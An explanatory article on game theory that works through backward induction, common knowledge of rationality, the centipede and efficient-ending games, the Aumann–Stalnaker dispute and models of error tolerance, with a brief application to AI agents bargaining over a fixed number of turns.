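# Common knowledge of rationality and cooperation among AI agents that observe each other's deviations

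## What do backward induction and common knowledge of rationality mean?

Backward induction is a method in game theory for predicting how rational players will act in a game with a known end. The analyst works out what the player with the last move would choose, takes that choice as given, and does the same for each earlier move, back to the first. Game theorists usually defend the prediction by assuming that the players' rationality is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists still disagree about how players should reason when one of them makes a move that the others did not expect from a rational player, and whether cooperation can continue after such a move.

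The philosopher David Hume gave an example of this reasoning in 1740, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to bring in the whole crop. The farmer whose corn ripens later works out that if she helps her neighbour, he will not return the help, because he will have nothing more to gain from her. So she does not help him, he does not help her, and each loses corn that they could have saved by working together.

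### Game trees, payoffs and strategies

A game tree is a diagram of everything that can happen in a game. Each vertex is a point at which one player must move, the branches from it are the moves open to that player, and every path through the tree ends in a payoff for each player. A payoff is a number that measures how good the player considers the outcome, so if Ann cares what happens to Bob, her payoffs already reflect it. In a game of perfect information, the players move one at a time and see every earlier move, as in chess.

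Much of the argument about backward induction concerns two small games of this kind, the efficient-ending game and the centipede. In both, Ann and Bob alternate moves, starting with Ann, and the player to move either stops the game or continues it. The payoffs below list Ann's first and Bob's second, and v1 to v4 are the vertices in order.

| How play ends | Efficient-ending game | Four-move centipede |
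|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at v1 | (2,2) | (1,1) |
| Bob stops at v2 | (1,1) | (0,3) |
| Ann stops at v3 | (0,0) | (2,2) |
| Bob stops at v4 | no such vertex | (1,4) |
| Nobody stops | (3,3) | (3,3) |

In *On Tolerance Analysis of Games with Belief Revision*, Taşdemir (2013) credits the efficient-ending game to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The game is named for its last end point, where both players get their highest payoff in the tree.

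The centipede game goes back to Rosenthal (1981), *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, which argues that a player should treat a game like this as a one-person decision problem and put a probability on every later choice before working backwards from the end. Brandenburger (2001), *The Power of Paradox*, describes a version with money. Ann has a stack of $2 and a stack of $1. She can end the game by taking the larger stack and leaving Bob the smaller, or she can pass both to him, and an umpire then adds $2 to the larger one. Bob can now take $4 and leave Ann $1, or pass the stacks back, and the game continues like this up to a limit that both players know. Every pass increases the total, but a player who passes does worse than by taking the money if the other player takes it at the next turn. The four-move version in the table has the same structure.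 The joint payoff rises from 2 to 6, and each player would like to stop just before the other does.

In each round of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They play four rounds, both know that there are four, and after each round both see what the other did. Because choices within a round are simultaneous, this is not strictly a game of perfect information. But both players know all earlier choices when a round begins, so backward induction can proceed round by round instead of move by move.

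*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) defines a strategy as a choice of move for every vertex at which the player would have to decide, including vertices that the player's own earlier moves put out of reach. Ann has two vertices in the centipede, v1 and v3, and therefore four strategies. One of them is to stop at both, although stopping at v1 means that the game never reaches v3. The tutorial also describes a "reduced" strategy that leaves out such unreachable moves, but backward induction needs the full version because whether Bob should stop at v2 depends on what Ann would do at v3. Her strategy must therefore include a move at v3 even if she plans to stop at v1. The number of moves to specify grows quickly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A full strategy for four rounds covers 85 situations, one in the first round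 and then 4, 16 and 64 in the later rounds, one for each possible history.

### Solving the games from the end

Apt and Simon present backward induction as a short algorithm. It starts at a vertex from which every branch leads straight to an end point. The player who moves there picks the branch that gives her the highest payoff. The algorithm writes the resulting payoffs at the vertex and erases everything beyond it, which makes the vertex an end point. It repeats these steps until only the first vertex remains. Apt and Simon prove that this finds exactly the game's "subgame perfect equilibria", the combinations of strategies from which no player could gain by changing only her own strategy, whether at the start or from any later vertex onward. There can be several solutions when branches tie, but no ties occur in these three games, so each has only one.

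In the efficient-ending game, the last vertex is v3, where Ann gets 0 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she continues. Bob at v2 therefore gets 1 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so he continues too. Ann at v1 gets 2 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she continues, and both players end up with 3.

The centipede goes the other way:

- At v4 Bob gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so he stops.
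- At v3 Ann gets 2 by stopping. If she continues, Bob stops at v4 and she gets 1, so she stops.
- At v2 Bob gets 3 by stopping and, given what Ann would do at v3, 2 by continuing. He stops.
- At v1 Ann gets 1 by stopping and 0 by continuing, so she stops and the game is over at (1,1).

Both players would have received three times as much if neither had ever stopped. Under the algorithm, Ann still stops at her first move in the longer, six-move centipede that Apt and Simon use. Stopping there gives (1,0), while continuing throughout would give (6,5).

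In the last round of the four-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. No later round could reward cooperation, so both defect. Since both will defect in the fourth round whatever happens in the third, a choice in the third round affects only that round's payoffs, and both defect for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to the second round and then the first. Each player gets 4 over the whole game, but would have got 12 if both had cooperated in every round.

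Backward induction prescribes cooperation in the efficient-ending game, so cooperation survives there as long as that reasoning holds. In the centipede game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives only if the reasoning fails at some point.

### What the players must know

The algorithm requires only a game tree and its payoffs, but rationality alone does not ensure that players will choose as it prescribes. A rational player, in the usual sense, chooses whatever maximises her expected payoff given what she knows or believes. As Brandenburger explains, that expectation depends on her own probabilities for what the other player will do, which can be mistaken. Suppose that Ann thinks it more likely than not that Bob would continue at v2 in the centipede, and that she plans to stop at v3. Continuing at v1 then gives her 2 with a probability above one half and 0 otherwise, which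 is better on average than the certain 1 from stopping. Continuing is therefore rational for her even if she is wrong about Bob.

Her behaviour depends on what she thinks about Bob, and on whether she knows it or only believes it. Theorists model both knowledge and belief with a set of possible states of the world, each of which settles everything relevant, including what every player would do. In each state, a player regards certain states as possible, and she knows a proposition if it holds in all of them, provided that the actual state is always among them. This condition ensures that whatever she knows is true. Without it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same model describes belief, which can be false. A player who only believes that Bob will stop may therefore see him continue and change her mind, which cannot happen if she knows that he will stop, because then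 he does stop.

The encyclopedia illustrates common knowledge with a class whose instructor will be late. Every student arrives knowing this, but each may think she is the only one who does. Then one student tells the class that the instructor said he would be late again. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know she knows, and so on without end. Formally, K(A) is the set of states at which every player knows the proposition A, and K(K(A)) is the set of states at which everyone knows that everyone knows A. A is common knowledge at a state if that state belongs to K(A), K(K(A)), K(K(K(A))), and every further set in the series.

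The solution of the centipede uses several of these levels. Bob's choice at v4 requires only that he be rational. To predict that choice, and so stop at v3, Ann must know that he is rational. Bob's choice at v2 requires him to know that Ann is rational and that she knows he is. At v1, Ann must know that Bob knows that she knows that he is rational. (Both must also know the payoffs, and know that the other knows them.) Hume's farmer needed just one level, since she had to predict only a single choice by her neighbour. Each extra move in the game requires another level. Common knowledge of rationality is an attractive assumption because it provides all the levels, however long the game is.

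Common knowledge of rationality is also a strong assumption. Brandenburger thinks it is reasonable to suppose that players are rational, but he also finds it realistic that a rational player might not be quite sure that the other player is rational, or that the other player believes she is. He quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called common knowledge of rationality an ideal condition, in the sense of an ideal gas, that real cases rarely satisfy. The prediction for the centipede game also fits poorly with experiments, in which people often continue.

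### The puzzle

A further difficulty would remain even if the players fully met the ideal condition. Ann stops at v1 because she expects that Bob would stop at v2, and Bob would stop at v2 because he expects that Ann would stop at v3. But if their rationality is common knowledge and the argument is correct, Ann never continues at v1, so Bob can find himself at v2 only if something he was certain of was false.

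Pacuit and Roy, in lecture slides on a similar three-move game, ask what Bob should think of Ann if he does have to move. She may have made a mistake, or she may not hold the beliefs about Bob that the argument requires. Either way, their rationality is not common knowledge, and Bob has lost his reason for expecting Ann to stop at v3. The argument for stopping at once thus relies on what a player would think after a move that the argument rules out. Aumann states much the same objection in *On the Centipede Game* (1998), though he considers it unsound.

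Bob's best choice at v2 in the centipede depends on what he expects Ann to do at v3. If he stops, he gets 3. If he continues, he gets 2 if Ann stops at v3, and 4 if she continues and he then stops at v4. He therefore does better by continuing if he thinks Ann is more likely than not to continue at v3. If her unexpected first move persuades him of that, he continues, and if Ann can foresee this, she has a reason to make that move. Ann can have a similar reason to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against a Bob who starts by cooperating and then copies her previous move, she earns 14 by cooperating for three rounds and defecting in the last, but only 8 by defecting throughout. Bob must decide what to infer about later rounds from her cooperation in the first.

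In the efficient-ending game, Bob's doubt about Ann can leave both players with 2 instead of 3, even though neither makes a foolish move given what they expect. Bob gets 1 by stopping at v2. If he continues, he gets 3 if Ann also continues and 0 if she blunders by stopping at v3. He should therefore stop if he puts the chance of that blunder above two thirds, and if Ann foresees this, she does best to take her 2 at v1. Bob has cause for such a doubt only if he was certain beforehand that Ann would stop at v1, so that her continuing looks to him like an error. The proofs seem to conflict on whether players whose rationality is common knowledge could have been certain of that. Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction, and Stalnaker proved that it does not. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* traces the conflict to two readings of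 what a player would do "if" she were to reach a given vertex.

Software agents can easily end up in games like these. Two AI agents that bargain for their users within a fixed number of turns both know which turn is the last, and each can check a complete record of the other's actions. Sooner or later one of them will make a move the other had ruled out. In a situation like the efficient-ending game, an agent that starts to doubt its partner's rationality after one odd move can keep both of them from reaching the best outcome. The same doubt may keep the game going past the first move if the situation is more like the centipede.

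## Does common knowledge of rationality imply backward induction?

Aumann gave the best-known defence of backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), proving that players in a game of perfect information reach the backward induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge. Stalnaker's counterexample concerns a game of the same kind, but Taşdemir points out that Stalnaker finds no fault with Aumann's proof. Both results can be correct because Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about what it means to be rational at a vertex that play never reaches.

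### Aumann's model

Apt and Simon set out the model in full. Each of its states includes a complete strategy for every player. Aumann represents what a player knows by an information partition, which groups together the states she cannot tell apart. In state ω, she considers possible exactly the states in ω's group. She follows the same strategy in every state of a group, so she knows her own strategy.

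In this model, two states are connected if a series of steps leads from one to the other, each between two states that some player cannot tell apart. A proposition is common knowledge at ω if it is true at ω and at every state connected to ω.

The partitions describe what the players know when play starts, as Aumann explains in his later note on the centipede game. The model does not describe what a player would believe after an unexpected move.

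To judge a choice at a vertex v, Aumann uses the mover's conditional payoff at v, which is what she would get if play began at v and everyone followed their strategies from there. She is rational at v if there is no other strategy that she knows would give her a higher conditional payoff. In symbols, player i is rational at v in state ω if for every alternative strategy t there is a state ω′ that she considers possible at ω such that

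h(s(ω′)) ≥ h(t, s₋ᵢ(ω′)).

Here h is player i's conditional payoff at v, s(ω′) is the combination of strategies the players follow in ω′, and s₋ᵢ(ω′) is that combination without i's strategy. Aumann calls a player substantively rational if she is rational in this sense at all her vertices, including those that she knows play will not reach.

Aumann's standard is lenient because it involves no probabilities. A player who thinks her choice will almost certainly turn out badly still counts as rational if she cannot rule out that it will turn out well. This leniency makes the theorem stronger, because anyone who maximises her expected payoff also meets the standard.

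Aumann's definition also tacitly assumes that a change in one player's plan leaves the other's unchanged. *To believe, or not to believe* (Artemov, 2010) illustrates this with a small example. Ann can stop and get 2. If she continues, she gets 3 if Bob also continues and 1 if he stops. Both players know that Bob plans to continue if Ann does and to stop if she stops. Ann should clearly continue, since she knows that this brings her 3. But in the state where both plan to stop, the definition compares her 2 with the 1 she would get by continuing while Bob still stopped, so it counts stopping as rational. The model therefore suits players who fix their plans separately before play starts.

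### The proof

Let E be the set of states at which the players' rationality is common knowledge. Every player is rational at every state in E. At a state in E, each player considers only states in E possible, because those states are connected to the actual one. These two facts justify backward induction in the four-move centipede. In every state in E, Bob plans to stop at v4, because he knows that stopping is better and it would be irrational to continue. At v3 Ann considers only states in E possible, so she knows that Bob would stop at v4, and she stops too. The same argument applies to Bob at v2 and to Ann at v1.

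The general proof has the same form. Take any vertex v, and suppose that in every state in E the players would make their backward induction moves at all later vertices. The player who moves at v knows this. If she planned any other move at v, she would know that the backward induction move would give her more, which contradicts her rationality. So in every state in E she would make her backward induction move at v too, and repeating this step extends the result back to the first vertex.

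The argument works only if the backward induction move is strictly better than the alternatives. Aumann ensures this by assuming that no player gets the same payoff at two different end points, and Apt and Simon show that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. The four-move centipede repeats some payoffs (Ann gets 1 at two end points), but the mover is not indifferent at any vertex, so the proof still holds.

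If rationality is common knowledge in Aumann's sense, the players therefore cooperate fully in the efficient-ending game, where backward induction leads to (3,3), but not in the centipede game.

The theorem covers the players' whole strategies, not only the moves they actually make. In the centipede, for instance, it implies that Bob would stop at v2, although Ann never gives him the chance. Critics of backward induction had already objected to such claims about moves that nobody gets to make.

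### The objection from surprise

The game theorist Ken Binmore questioned the rationality of backward induction in 1987. He later explained in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that he had claimed rational players would not necessarily use their backward induction strategies after someone had departed from the backward induction path. He believed that other theorists had generally accepted this by then. Philip Reny, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden raised similar objections in the late 1980s. According to *Backward induction in games*, these critics regard the assumptions needed to defend the method as quite implausible, if not incoherent.

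A long centipede game illustrates their point. Suppose that play has reached the fiftieth vertex, where Bob must move. By backward induction, he should stop because Ann would stop at the next vertex. But Ann has had 25 chances to stop and has continued every time. Her record is Bob's only evidence about how she plays, and all of it counts against the prediction. Bob himself has continued 24 times when he should have stopped, so he may even wonder how rational his own later choices will be. Backward induction nevertheless treats the fiftieth vertex as the start of a new game between players with no history.

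The critics only need to show that Bob could rationally stop believing that Ann is rational, not that he must, because Ann then cannot predict how he would respond if she continued. Pettit and Sugden made this argument about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates in the first round destroys the shared belief in rationality that the prediction for the remaining rounds depends on.

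Theorists drew different conclusions from this. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul report that Binmore and Stalnaker, among others, found the standard models of games incomplete, while Bicchieri and others found common knowledge of rationality problematic or even inconsistent in games with several moves. Reny concluded that backward induction does not follow from common certainty of rationality, where being certain of something means believing it with probability 1.

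### Aumann's reply

Binmore published a critical note on Aumann's theorem in 1996, and Aumann replied in the same journal. In a later note on the centipede game, Aumann calls the objection unsound, citing that reply and his original paper. He adds that players have common knowledge at the start of play, whereas a choice is rational or irrational relative to the information the player has when she makes it. In his view, it makes perfect sense for players to know at the start that each of them will choose rationally if and when her turn comes.

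The proof supports him insofar as it uses no premise about what Bob would believe after a surprise. It relies only on the partitions, which describe what the players know at the start of play. The assumption of common knowledge, as Aumann states it, is also consistent, so the charge of incoherence fails against it. Apt and Simon repeat Aumann's demonstration of this, a model with a single state in which all players follow their backward induction strategies. In that state, everyone knows everyone's strategy, every player is rational at every vertex, and all of this is common knowledge.

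The worry about unreached vertices is harder to dismiss. Aumann also considered a weaker condition, material rationality, which requires a player to be rational only at those of her vertices that play reaches. Common knowledge of material rationality does not always lead to backward induction, though Aumann later proved that it does in the centipede game.

In the efficient-ending game, the weaker condition, material rationality, allows play to end at v1. Suppose that Ann stops at v1, that Bob would stop at v2, that Ann would continue at v3, and that both players know all this. Ann gets 2 by stopping and would get 1 by continuing, so she is rational at the only vertex that play reaches. Bob never moves, so material rationality doesn't constrain him. The players end up with 2 each instead of 3. Substantive rationality excludes this outcome because Bob knows that Ann would continue at v3, so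 he would have to continue at v2. Aumann's conclusion in this game therefore depends entirely on whether Bob's choice at v2 must be rational even though play never reaches v2.

Dekel and Gul trace such puzzles in general to the way an analyst checks whether a player is rational. The analyst compares what the player gets from the predicted choice with what she would get from another, but assumptions about her own behaviour may no longer hold when she considers that other choice. Dekel and Gul illustrate this with a familiar fallacy about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The two players are in identical positions and will presumably act alike, so each might conclude that if she cooperates, the other will too. This reasoning still assumes that they act alike even as she considers acting differently. In a game tree, the other player also sees the deviation, so the analyst has to work out how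 he interprets it. Dekel and Gul conclude that common knowledge of rationality does not yield the backward induction outcome in their formal model.

### Two readings of "if"

Stalnaker developed his models of belief revision in papers from 1996 and 1998. In these models, players may change their minds about one another's rationality after a move they had ruled out, even if they only imagine the move. Halpern recounts that game theorists and philosophers at a 1998 conference held a two-and-a-half-hour round table on common knowledge of rationality and backward induction. Aumann stated his theorem that the first implies the second, and Stalnaker stated the opposite theorem.

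Halpern (2001) describes a single model in which both theorems are true under suitable assumptions. In his analysis, Aumann and Stalnaker differ over how to interpret the sentence "if play were to reach vertex v, the player would be rational there". Aumann keeps the player's actual strategy and knowledge fixed and asks whether her plan for v makes sense given them. Stalnaker considers the nearest state in which play does reach v and asks whether the player is rational in that state, given what she considers possible there.

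Halpern makes the idea of a nearest state precise with a selection function. For each state ω and vertex v, it gives a state f(ω, v), the state closest to ω in which play reaches v. It must satisfy three conditions, which Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, list as follows:

- **F1.** Play reaches v in the state f(ω, v).
- **F2.** If play already reaches v in ω, then f(ω, v) is ω itself.
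- **F3.** The players' strategies in f(ω, v) and in ω agree at v and at every vertex after it.

F3 means that someone who imagines play reaching v changes earlier moves where necessary and leaves later ones alone. F3 does not limit how the players' beliefs may differ between the two states. Halpern considers all three conditions reasonable for games in general, not just those of perfect information. He describes his model as a variant of Stalnaker's 1996 model, designed to stay as close as possible to Aumann's. He believes it is essentially what Stalnaker had in mind at the round table.

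A player is then rational in Stalnaker's sense at v in state ω if she is rational in Aumann's sense at v in state f(ω, v). F2 ensures that the two senses can differ only at vertices that play does not reach.

### The five-state model

Halpern's counterexample is a model of the efficient-ending game with five states:

| State | Ann at v1 | Bob at v2 | Ann at v3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω1 | stop | stop | continue | (2,2) |
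| ω2 | continue | stop | continue | (1,1) |
| ω3 | continue | stop | stop | (1,1) |
| ω4 | continue | continue | continue | (3,3) |
| ω5 | continue | continue | stop | (0,0) |

Ann can tell all five states apart. Bob can too, except that he cannot distinguish ω2 from ω3. The actual state is ω1. Since neither player considers any other state possible at ω1, everything true there is common knowledge, including both players' complete strategies.

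Artemov observes that the three conditions determine the selection function uniquely. The nearest state to ω1 in which play reaches v2 must have Ann continue at v1 and keep the moves at v2 and v3 the same, and only ω2 fits. For play to reach v3 from ω1, both players must continue and Ann's move at v3 must stay the same, so the nearest state is ω4. Similarly, ω4 is the nearest state to ω2 in which play reaches v3, and ω5 is the nearest such state to ω3. In all other cases play already reaches the vertex, so the state does not change.

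Each player's rationality at ω1, in Stalnaker's sense, now takes only a few comparisons to check:

- **Ann at v1.** Play reaches v1 in ω1, so her choice is judged there. She knows that Bob would stop at v2. Stopping gives her 2 and continuing would give her 1, so she is rational.
- **Bob at v2.** The nearest state in which play reaches v2 is ω2, and there Bob also considers ω3 possible. He gets 1 by stopping in either state. By continuing he would get 3 if the state is ω2, but 0 if it is ω3. He does not know that continuing would be better, so he is rational.
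- **Ann at v3.** The nearest state in which play reaches v3 is ω4. She gets 3 by continuing and would get 0 by stopping, so she is rational.

Both players are therefore substantively rational at ω1, and this is common knowledge. But Ann stops immediately, so they get 2 each instead of the 3 each that backward induction would have given them.

The reason is what Bob would think of Ann at v2. In both ω2 and ω3, Ann continues at v1 even though she knows that Bob will stop, so she gets 1 when she could have had 2. Bob therefore knows that she has made one error, but he doesn't know whether she will make another at v3, as she does in ω3. If he could tell ω2 from ω3, he would know in ω2 that she was going to continue at v3, and stopping would be irrational. The result thus depends on Bob's partition not separating ω2 from ω3.

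Under Aumann's definition, however, Bob's plan is judged in ω1 itself, and Pacuit and Roy point out that he is then not rational at v2. In ω1, he considers only ω1 possible, and Ann would continue at v3 in that state. He therefore knows that continuing at v2 would give him 3 and stopping only 1. Since Bob is not substantively rational in Aumann's sense, ω1 does not contradict Aumann's theorem.

Players whose rationality is common knowledge can also reach the cooperative outcome in this model, so Stalnaker's assumptions are compatible with both outcomes of the game. In ω4, play reaches all three vertices, every move is the best one available, and both players know exactly which state they are in. Their rationality is common knowledge there too, in either sense, and they get (3,3).

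Under the lenient definition, Bob can rationally stop whenever he cannot rule out ω3. If he maximised his expected payoff instead, he would stop only if he gave ω3 a probability above two thirds. He would then have to infer from one error that Ann would probably make a second. The second error would be more obvious, because at v3 Ann can see that 3 is better than 0 without any belief about Bob. The model allows Bob to draw that conclusion from the first error but includes nothing to justify it.

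### The condition that restores backward induction

Halpern recovers Aumann's conclusion with one more condition on the selection function.

- **F4.** If a player considers a state ω′ possible in f(ω, v), then in ω she already considers possible some state ω″ whose strategies agree with those in ω′ at v and at every later vertex.

This means that when a player imagines play at v, she still rules out every continuation she had already ruled out, and she may rule out others. For her beliefs to stay the same, the converse condition would also have to hold, but Halpern omits it because the theorem does not need it.

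With F1 to F4 in place, common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction even in Stalnaker's sense. The proof that Pacuit and Roy give is Aumann's induction with an extra step. Assume that the players would make their backward induction moves at every vertex after v, in every state connected to the actual one. Now suppose that in one of those states, ω, the mover plans some other move at v:

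1. She is rational at v in f(ω, v). So among the states that she considers possible there, at least one, ω′, is a state in which her planned move does at least as well as the backward induction move.
2. By F4, she considers possible in ω a state ω″ with the same moves as ω′ from v onwards.
3. Since ω″ is connected to the actual state, the players make their backward induction moves after v in ω″, and therefore in ω′ too.
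4. But against those moves her planned move is strictly worse than the backward induction move, which contradicts step 1.

Step 2 of this argument fails in the five-state model. Bob's decision to stop at v2 makes sense because of ω3, in which Ann stops at v3. But in ω1 he considers only ω1 possible, and there Ann continues at v3. He had already ruled out that Ann would stop at v3, so the model violates F4.

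Halpern mentions another condition one might reasonably add. If a player thinks at ω that play may reach v, then the nearest state where it does should be one she considers possible at ω. The five-state model satisfies this condition, so the condition cannot replace F4. In ω1, Bob is sure that play will not reach v2, so the condition does not restrict what he would believe if it did.

In these terms, Binmore and the other critics are objecting to F4. They see no reason why a rational player who sees another player do something he was certain she would not do should keep excluding everything he excluded before. The two theorems cannot settle this, because each assumes a different answer.

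### Artemov's criticism of the example

Artemov accepts the formal result but disputes what it shows about common knowledge of rationality. He objects, among other things, that the example is artificial. Halpern's version makes it common knowledge that Ann stops at v1, that Bob would stop at v2 and that Ann would continue at v3, but neither the payoffs nor the players' rationality gives any reason for this. Artemov remarks that there is hardly a game left to play when everyone's complete strategy is common knowledge. He suggests studying games in which the players start out knowing that the others are rational but not which moves they will make.

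The assumption also rules out a natural interpretation of Ann's first move. If she continues at v1, Bob might well think that she is trying to get them both to (3,3), since giving up a guaranteed 2 would make no sense if she planned to stop at v3 for 0. If he kept believing in her rationality for as long as her moves allowed, he would then expect her to continue at v3. He cannot reason this way in the five-state model, because Ann knows that he will stop, so her move is an error whatever she intends to do later. Taşdemir acknowledges the same limitation in his own model, where he sees no way to treat an imagined error as a signal that the player is aiming for the best outcome.

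However, the players can reach (2,2) without the artificial assumption that someone's strategy is common knowledge. Dekel and Gul prefer to assume common certainty of rationality, and they describe a procedure for finding the strategies it allows. The procedure first deletes every weakly dominated strategy, for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. After that single round, it repeatedly deletes strongly dominated strategies, for which some alternative always does better. In the efficient-ending game, the first round removes only Ann's plan to continue at v1 and stop at v3, which gives her at most 1 when she could have 2. Bob's plan to stop at v2 survives that round because it is better than continuing against Ann's deleted plan. It survives the later rounds because it does as well as continuing if Ann stops at v1. Ann's plan to stop at v1 also survives, since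 it is best if she expects Bob to stop.

Artemov's other complaint is about the word "knowledge". Philosophers usually regard what a person knows as secure against revision, but Bob knows at ω1 that Ann would continue at v3, as Ann does, and no longer knows it at ω2. Since ω2 is not connected to ω1, common knowledge at ω1 does not guarantee anything about what Bob would think at ω2. Artemov concludes that this "knowledge" of rationality behaves like belief, and that the example is really about rational players with a common belief in one another's rationality. Dekel and Gul's procedure does not answer this complaint, because it too assumes certainty rather than knowledge.

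A defender of the example could answer that nobody in it ever loses knowledge. Ann stops at v1, as both players knew she would, and the game ends. Bob becomes unsure of her rationality only in ω2, a state that never occurs. Yet Ann stops because of what he would do there. The remaining dispute is whether knowledge of a player's rationality must hold in hypothetical situations as well as real ones. Artemov's own proposal, robust knowledge of rationality, requires this, and he uses it to recover backward induction.

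## How many errors can agents tolerate before the prediction changes?

Players with robust knowledge of rationality keep expecting one another to choose rationally for the rest of the game, whatever moves they see or imagine. In the efficient-ending game, Ann's first move may surprise Bob, but he still expects her to choose rationally at v3. Artemov shows that backward induction follows from this condition, even in models where players can revise their beliefs.

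The proof is the usual induction from the last vertex. It works because every mover expects rational choices at the later vertices in any situation she can imagine. Halpern's five-state model does not meet this condition, because when Bob imagines himself at v2, he considers it possible that Ann would stop at v3 and get 0.

Artemov also describes a game in which players who lose faith in each other's rationality after one error cannot settle on any solution. Holmes moves at v1 and v3, and Moriarty moves at v2. Holmes gains by continuing at v1 only if Moriarty then stops at v2, and Moriarty would stop only if he doubted that Holmes would choose rationally at v3. If stopping is Holmes's rational first move, continuing would look like an error, so Moriarty would lose faith in him and play safe by stopping. But then Holmes does better by continuing, so stopping can't be rational. If continuing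 is rational, Moriarty would keep his faith and continue too, and Holmes would have done better to stop, so continuing can't be rational either. If Moriarty has robust knowledge of rationality, he continues whatever Holmes has done, so Holmes stops at once.

The circularity arises only if Moriarty must stop believing that the other player is rational after an error. Halpern's model allows a player to drop that belief but does not require it.

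### Why one mistake need not disqualify a player

If Bob has robust knowledge that Ann is rational, he will go on trusting her however many errors she makes, while Stalnaker's players may stop trusting each other after one. Artemov thinks both policies make sense, but he suspects that people rarely lose all trust in someone over a single mistake. He therefore called for an analysis of games with "a certain degree of error-tolerance". The mistakes he thinks should not disqualify a player include random errors, friendly fire, mistakes that people make while learning, and failures to communicate a plan or carry it out.

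One of his illustrations is the Battle of Barnet in 1471. Oxford's men returned to the fight through fog and came up unexpectedly behind their allies, Montagu's troops, who took them for enemy reserves and shot at them. Oxford's men cried treachery, struck back and began to withdraw, and their enemy, Edward IV, won the battle. Montagu's men were wrong about who was approaching, but they were still loyal and acting sensibly on what they could see. The alliance might have survived if Oxford's men had tolerated one volley.

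Artemov also quotes a Russian proverb that a beaten man is worth two unbeaten ones. Someone who has made a mistake may have learned from it, so the mistake need not lower others' trust in what that person will do next.

### How to count errors

Taşdemir's 2013 model adds one number to Halpern's, the tolerance n. Players keep their beliefs about one another's future moves through each player's first n errors and may revise them after that. The states, the partitions and the selection function with conditions F1 to F3 stay the same.

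The model first needs a definition of error that also covers moves nobody makes. To test whether a move m at vertex v would be rational for Ann in state ω, the analyst takes a state that Ann considers possible in ω, replaces her planned move at v with m, and leaves all other moves unchanged. The move m is rational if Ann would be rational at v, in Aumann's sense, in some state with the resulting strategies. Only one of the states she considers possible has to pass this test, so m is an error if none of them does.

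A vertex v is an n-error vertex in state ω if n is the largest number of errors that any one player makes on the way from the first vertex to v. To count the errors, the analyst checks the move at each vertex along the way in the state nearest to ω in which play reaches that vertex. Errors by different players are not added together, so if Ann makes two errors on the way to v and Bob makes one, v is a 2-error vertex.

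Tolerance enters through one further condition on the selection function:

- **F4n.** If v is a k-error vertex in ω and k is no greater than n, then Halpern's condition F4 holds at v in ω for the player who moves there.

With at most n errors, a player who imagines being at v therefore still rules out every continuation she ruled out before. With more than n, F4n does not limit what she may consider possible.

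Taşdemir identifies Stalnaker's players with n = 0, since a single hypothetical error removes the restrictions on their beliefs. Aumann's players tolerate any number of errors, so F4n holds at every vertex. The match with Stalnaker is not quite exact, because even with n = 0, F4n restricts beliefs at a vertex that play could reach without any error but does not reach. F1 to F3 alone would leave beliefs there unrestricted.

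### How long a game can be

Taşdemir proves that if the players have common knowledge of substantive rationality, in Stalnaker's sense, and of n-tolerance, then every game with fewer than 2n+3 moves on its longest path has only the backward induction solution. Taşdemir also proves that this bound is tight, because for every n there is a game with exactly 2n+3 moves on its longest path that also has a different solution.

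| Errors tolerated per player (n) | Longest length at which only backward induction is possible | Shortest game with another solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 moves | 3 moves |
| 1 | 4 moves | 5 moves |
| 2 | 6 moves | 7 moves |
| 5 | 12 moves | 13 moves |

The proof of the first theorem counts the moves that can come before a player's decision. Take any game with at most 2n+2 moves.

1. At a vertex from which every branch leads straight to an end point, the mover needs no belief about anyone else. Rationality alone makes her choose the backward induction move.
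2. At any other vertex v, at least two moves are still to come on some path, the move at v and one after it. At most 2n moves can therefore come before v.
3. No player moves twice in a row, so each player makes at most n of those 2n moves.
4. Even if every one of them is an error, v is at most an n-error vertex, and F4n applies there.

Halpern's proof needs F4 only at vertices where the mover must predict someone else's later choice. Steps 2 to 4 show that F4n covers all of those vertices, so the induction still works. Taşdemir instead finishes the proof by citing Artemov's argument for robust knowledge, which leads to the same conclusion.

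The theorem also needs the condition on ties that Apt and Simon attach to Aumann's theorem, which Taşdemir does not state.

### The five-move game

For n = 1, Taşdemir's counterexample is a longer version of the efficient-ending game. Ann and Bob take turns, and their payoffs are equal wherever the game ends. If nobody stops, each gets 5, the best outcome for both and the one backward induction leads to.

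| Vertex | Mover | Payoffs if the mover stops | Ann's errors so far | Bob's errors so far | Does F4n apply for n = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Ann | (4,4) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| v2 | Bob | (3,3) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| v3 | Ann | (2,2) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| v4 | Bob | (1,1) | 2 | 1 | no |
| v5 | Ann | (0,0) | 2 | 1 | no |

In the other solution, both players plan to stop at every vertex from v1 to v4, and Ann plans to continue at v5 if play were to get there. These plans are common knowledge. Ann stops at v1, and each player gets 4.

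The error counts in the table follow from what each player would know at each node. Ann's first error would be continuing at v1, because she would know that Bob was going to stop at v2, which would give her 3 instead of 4. Bob would make the same kind of error by continuing at v2, because he knows that Ann would stop at v3 and leave him with 2 instead of 3. Ann's second error would be continuing at v3, where she could stop and get 2 but would get only 1 when Bob stopped at v4. Continuing at v4 would not be an error for Bob, because at that point he thinks Ann may continue at v5, which would give him 5.

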